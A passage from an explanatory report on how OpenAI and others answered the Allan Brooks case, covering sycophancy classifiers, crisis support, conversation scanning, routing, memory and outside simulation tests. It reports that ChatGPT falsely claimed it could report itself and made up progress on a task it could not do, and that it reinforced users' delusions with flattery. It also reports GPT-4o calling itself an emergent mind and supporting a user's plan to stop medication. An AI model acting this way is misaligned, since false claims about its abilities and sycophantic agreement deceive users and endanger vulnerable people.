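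Another team at OpenAI could still have been running these or similar classifiers on live conversations. The company's reply to Fortune, as Nolan quotes it, doesn't address the question. If OpenAI was running them, it probably had about three weeks of warnings about Brooks and did nothing effective with them. If it wasn't, it had published a way to measure excessive agreement but wasn't using it on its main product, even after withdrawing an update for that fault in April. Adler told Nolan that AI companies should spell out the behaviour they don't want, measure whether it is happening, and then act on the result. OpenAI had done the first by writing the classifiers, but it is unclear whether it failed at the second or the third.

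## Adler's recommendations and what has been done about them

Adler told Nolan that he didn't think the faults he had found were impossible to fix. His study recommends several changes to the chatbot and to how a company looks after its users. OpenAI has since adopted a version of most of them, but its newest measures are aimed at suicide and violence rather than delusions like Brooks's.

### Honest answers about what ChatGPT can do

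When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it should have said that it couldn't and given him an address where he could complain. To get that answer reliably, a company can list the model's tools and limits in the system prompt, and train the model on questions about its abilities, counting invented abilities as errors. It can also build the reporting tool that ChatGPT falsely claimed to have.

A chatbot can invent abilities that nobody thought to rule out in a list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an account of research at OpenAI, describes a user who waited for hours while ChatGPT claimed to be working on a task in the background. It couldn't do this, and it made up progress before admitting so. To avoid such claims, a model needs a general habit of admitting what it can't do, which is harder to train than a set of facts.

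OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already required them to be forthright about their knowledge and capabilities, as Adler recommends. Sheahan reports that AI systems reviewing real conversations found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and a further gain in honesty with GPT-5.1. She gives no separate figure for false claims about the models' own abilities. OpenAI doesn't mention a reporting tool in its later posts about its mental health work.

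### People who can answer a user in crisis

Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Adler also wants companies to staff their support teams with people trained to handle experiences like Brooks's. Someone with that training would have recognised Brooks's email as a safety report and passed it to Trust and Safety instead of suggesting personalization settings.

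OpenAI could probably afford to handle messages from users in crisis. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. If one in 100,000 of them wrote to OpenAI about a crisis each week, and each message took an hour to handle, the work would take 8,000 hours a week, or about 200 full-time staff. The message rate and handling time are guesses, but unless they are far too low, the expense isn't prohibitive for a company of OpenAI's size.

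OpenAI was taking a different approach. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, quotes its plan to "reimagine support as an AI operating model that continuously learns and improves". Software could sort urgent messages faster than an overworked team. But users who complained that a chatbot had deceived them would then be dealing with another AI system, and they would need some assurance that a person would eventually read their complaints.

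Parents who use the controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 receive safety notifications about their teenagers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announced a similar feature for adults, who would be able to name a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support. Whether this would have helped Brooks would have depended largely on whom he named, since his brother told him to snap out of it while his friends were excited by the screenshots.

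Neither feature shows whether support now handles complaints better. Georgetown Law's *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) proposes that companies publish the number of complaints they receive about sycophancy and keep a public record of response times. It gives 24 hours as an example for high-risk outputs. OpenAI's posts contain no such figures.

### Scanning conversations for trouble

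Adler's main technical recommendation is to run the safety classifiers on live conversations and act on the results. In Brooks's case, a long run of flags for excessive agreement could have prompted a change in how ChatGPT answered him. Zeff notes that OpenAI called its work with the MIT Media Lab a first step and didn't commit to using the tools in practice.

Adler also proposes scanning for users at risk, which is much harder than testing ChatGPT's behaviour, as he did, because such users are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users, the roughly 560,000 people mentioned earlier.

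Assume that a test catches 90% of those people. How useful it is then depends almost entirely on how often it wrongly flags everyone else:

| | 1% of others wrongly flagged | 0.01% of others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 504,000 | 504,000 |
| Other people flagged | 7,994,400 | 79,944 |
| Total flagged | about 8.5 million | about 584,000 |
| Share who are true cases | about 6% | about 86% |

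In general, if a fraction p of users are true cases, and the test catches a fraction s of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of flagged people who are true cases is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 0.07% of cases are unsafe and a detector catches 90% of them, false alarms outnumber correct detections once the detector wrongly flags more than about 0.06% of the safe cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations.

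A 6% hit rate is good enough for suggesting a break or replying with less flattery, because the eight million people flagged by mistake would lose very little. That rate is far too low for locking accounts, having staff read private chats or calling someone's family, because about 94 of every 100 interventions would be mistakes. Even the better test would wrongly flag 80,000 people in a week.

A company could use the cheap test first, then check the flagged conversations more carefully with a second test. If the second test also caught 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about 85% of the people flagged by both tests would be true cases. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and two language models might both wrongly flag the same novelist.

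The 0.07% estimate is uncertain. If OpenAI's detection method wrongly flagged seven healthy users in 10,000 and the company didn't correct for this, false alarms alone could produce the whole estimate. The estimate could also be too low. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They pointed to studies in which 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Brooks might not have counted towards the 0.07%, since his therapist didn't think he was psychotic.

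Scanning users' messages for mania also raises privacy concerns. People confide in ChatGPT, and a scan would produce a guess about the mental health of everyone it examines, most of whom are well. Staff could misuse that guess, or a court could demand it. Some users would stop confiding or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Classifying only ChatGPT's messages is less invasive. It also suits the Brooks case better, because a company doesn't need to diagnose a user to notice that its chatbot is calling him a genius in nine replies out of ten. But the classifier still has to process the conversation, and an overcautious one would spoil role-play and discourage discussion of odd ideas that might be right.

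OpenAI now measures signs of distress in live traffic, and features such as parental notifications depend on detecting distress. Its posts don't mention monitoring for the excessive agreement that Adler found.

### Finding the other Brookses

In his email to support, Brooks warned that others might not be as lucky as he had been. To find such people, Adler recommends conceptual search, which looks for passages with a similar meaning instead of particular words. Typically, software converts each passage into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and then ranks conversations by how close they are to an example. A keyword search for "chronoarithmics" would find almost nobody except Brooks, and would miss some of his own messages because ChatGPT kept changing the spelling. Conceptual search could look for chatbots telling amateurs that they had made a historic discovery,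 and so find people with quite different theories.

The method finds conversations that resemble a known case, so it can miss new kinds of harm. It would also turn up conversations from working scientists and people writing fiction. It makes the privacy problem worse, since someone presumably has to read the matches before the company acts on them. Georgetown Law suggests using such a list to notify people directly that they received harmful sycophantic output and show them examples.

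Sheahan describes the closest work OpenAI has made public to what Adler recommends. OpenAI uses AI judges to search past conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse, check whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group the failures by theme. Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. The analysis included only conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, which respects their choice but leaves out everyone else.

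This approach can discover faults nobody has listed, but it would probably have been slow to find Brooks. It starts by looking for a worsening mood, and users show little sign of one while they are still enjoying a delusion. Brooks was thrilled for much of the three weeks.

### New chats and what memory brings back

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The process that kept the flattery going is probably the cause. As agreement accumulates in the conversation, the company's standing instructions stay the same length and so make up less of the text. A slow drift is also hard to catch because each message goes only slightly further than the last. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a review of 17 press cases in which Morrin and colleagues saw some users move from ordinary practical use to a consuming fixation.

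Adler wants chatbots to nudge people towards new chats. In a new chat, without the old text, ChatGPT would have had to judge Brooks's theory afresh. According to Zeff, OpenAI says it already nudges users this way. It has also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, but these are a weaker remedy, since the old text is still there if the user returns to the same chat.

Memory undoes part of the benefit of starting a new chat. A stored note that the user is developing a new mathematical framework would bring the false premise into the new chat as a fact about him. The new chat would lack the million words of agreement, though, so a restart should still help somewhat. OpenAI could measure how much it helps by putting the same question to a model in a long chat, in a new chat with memory and in a new chat without it. Georgetown Law calls on companies to run and publish such experiments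 on both memory and session length.

Nudging users to start new chats is inconvenient for them, but the stronger objection is that a restart discards evidence that something is wrong, such as missed meals, sleepless nights and the user repeatedly asking whether he is delusional. A model that used this evidence well would become more careful as the conversation went on.

OpenAI's latest work relies on this idea. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 14 May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes and ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its internal tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases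 of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the wider set of updates improved them by 50% and 16% respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these percentages don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI names biology and cyber safety as possible extensions but doesn't mention delusions. Someone in Brooks's position could therefore open a new chat in which ChatGPT has access to memories of his supposed discovery but not to a safety summary noting that he has stopped eating.

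### Sending sensitive messages to another model

A router, which selects a model to answer each message based on its content, could have moved Brooks off GPT-4o partway through the conversation. It can send a question about pi to a fast model and a frightened message to a more careful one. Adler noted that OpenAI seemed to be doing something like this with GPT-5. OpenAI said that by October 2025 it was also re-routing sensitive conversations that began with other models.

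A router has to recognise a sensitive message before it can switch models, and much of what Brooks typed looked like mathematics. His questions about whether he was delusional would have been easier to detect. The new model also has to avoid reinforcing false claims already in the conversation. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reinforced them in the Times's test, so switching to either in May 2025 might have achieved little.

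It is also fair to ask why a company with a safer model should send it only some messages. OpenAI eventually took the simpler course of retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after releasing GPT-5. That probably did more than any router to prevent an exact repeat of Brooks's conversation on ChatGPT. Whether it prevents similar ones depends on how much better the newer models are.

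### OpenAI's figures for its newer models

In the October 2025 post, OpenAI claimed that an update to GPT-5 had cut responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. It reported three kinds of result:

| Area | Reduction in live use, against August's GPT-5 | Reduction against GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Automated test score, earlier and updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
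| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The 39% reduction is the most relevant to Brooks's case because it compares the update with the model he used and is based on human experts' judgments. It is also the smallest reduction in the table. About three-fifths of the undesired responses remained, on a set of deliberately difficult conversations. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so what counted as a bad response was itself open to dispute.

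The jump from 27% to 92% overstates the improvement because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, the company built the new tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, since a model can answer the same prompt well one day and badly the next. A different model would therefore score higher on these tests even if it were no better overall. Still, this effect is unlikely to account for a gain of 65 percentage points.

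Georgetown Law objects that OpenAI didn't describe its method in detail, explain its choice of categories or commit to regular updates. It also questions how independent the company's clinicians are. OpenAI had warned that future figures may not be comparable with these, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether harm is falling. Adler criticized the company in the New York Times the day after OpenAI's post. According to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, he argued that it wasn't doing enough. This fits his earlier warning about what AI companies choose to publish.

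OpenAI promised in October to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. In February 2026 it said it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The results it published in May concern suicide and violence, so they provide little information about delusions.

### Tests by outsiders

The most useful independent evidence is a preprint from the City University of New York and King's College London, which 404 Media covered in April 2026. The researchers invented a user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn and believed that the world was a computer simulation. They drew on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They tested five models at the first message, after 50 turns of conversation, and after all 116 turns.

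GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskiest models tested, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest. GPT-4o denied having any consciousness at the start, but by the end it called itself "an emergent mind". When Lee wanted to stop taking his medication, GPT-4o suggested that he keep a log of what he perceived without the medication. GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter to Lee's family presenting the simulation as real and instead offered one saying that he was struggling and needed help, while Claude told him to call someone.

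The two safer models also became more cautious as the conversation got longer. This is the best evidence that long chats don't have to weaken safeguards, and it supports Adler's view that companies can fix the problem. Luke Nicholls, one of the researchers, draws the same conclusion and thinks it's reasonable to hold AI companies to a higher standard now that some have managed it.

Other simulations have produced alarming replies. McGill University describes one in which researchers fed Gemini subtle delusions, then said they were going to London's tallest building to share a message with the world. Gemini wished them "profound clarity". MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis* reports that Pat Pataranutaporn's team simulated more than 2,000 scenarios based on 18 reported cases. He presents this as a first step while good studies with people are lacking.

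A model that spots a simulated user like Lee, who was plainly unwell, may miss someone like Brooks, who came across as a cheerful amateur with a theory. Evidence from real cases arrives slowly. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT persisted in a religious delusion after he said he feared he was delusional, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). He could not face reading the logs for six months, which suggests that the conversations date from January 2026 or earlier, when GPT-4o was still available. Outside tests also go out of date quickly. Within a month of the preprint that praised GPT-5.2, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, which the preprint did not cover.
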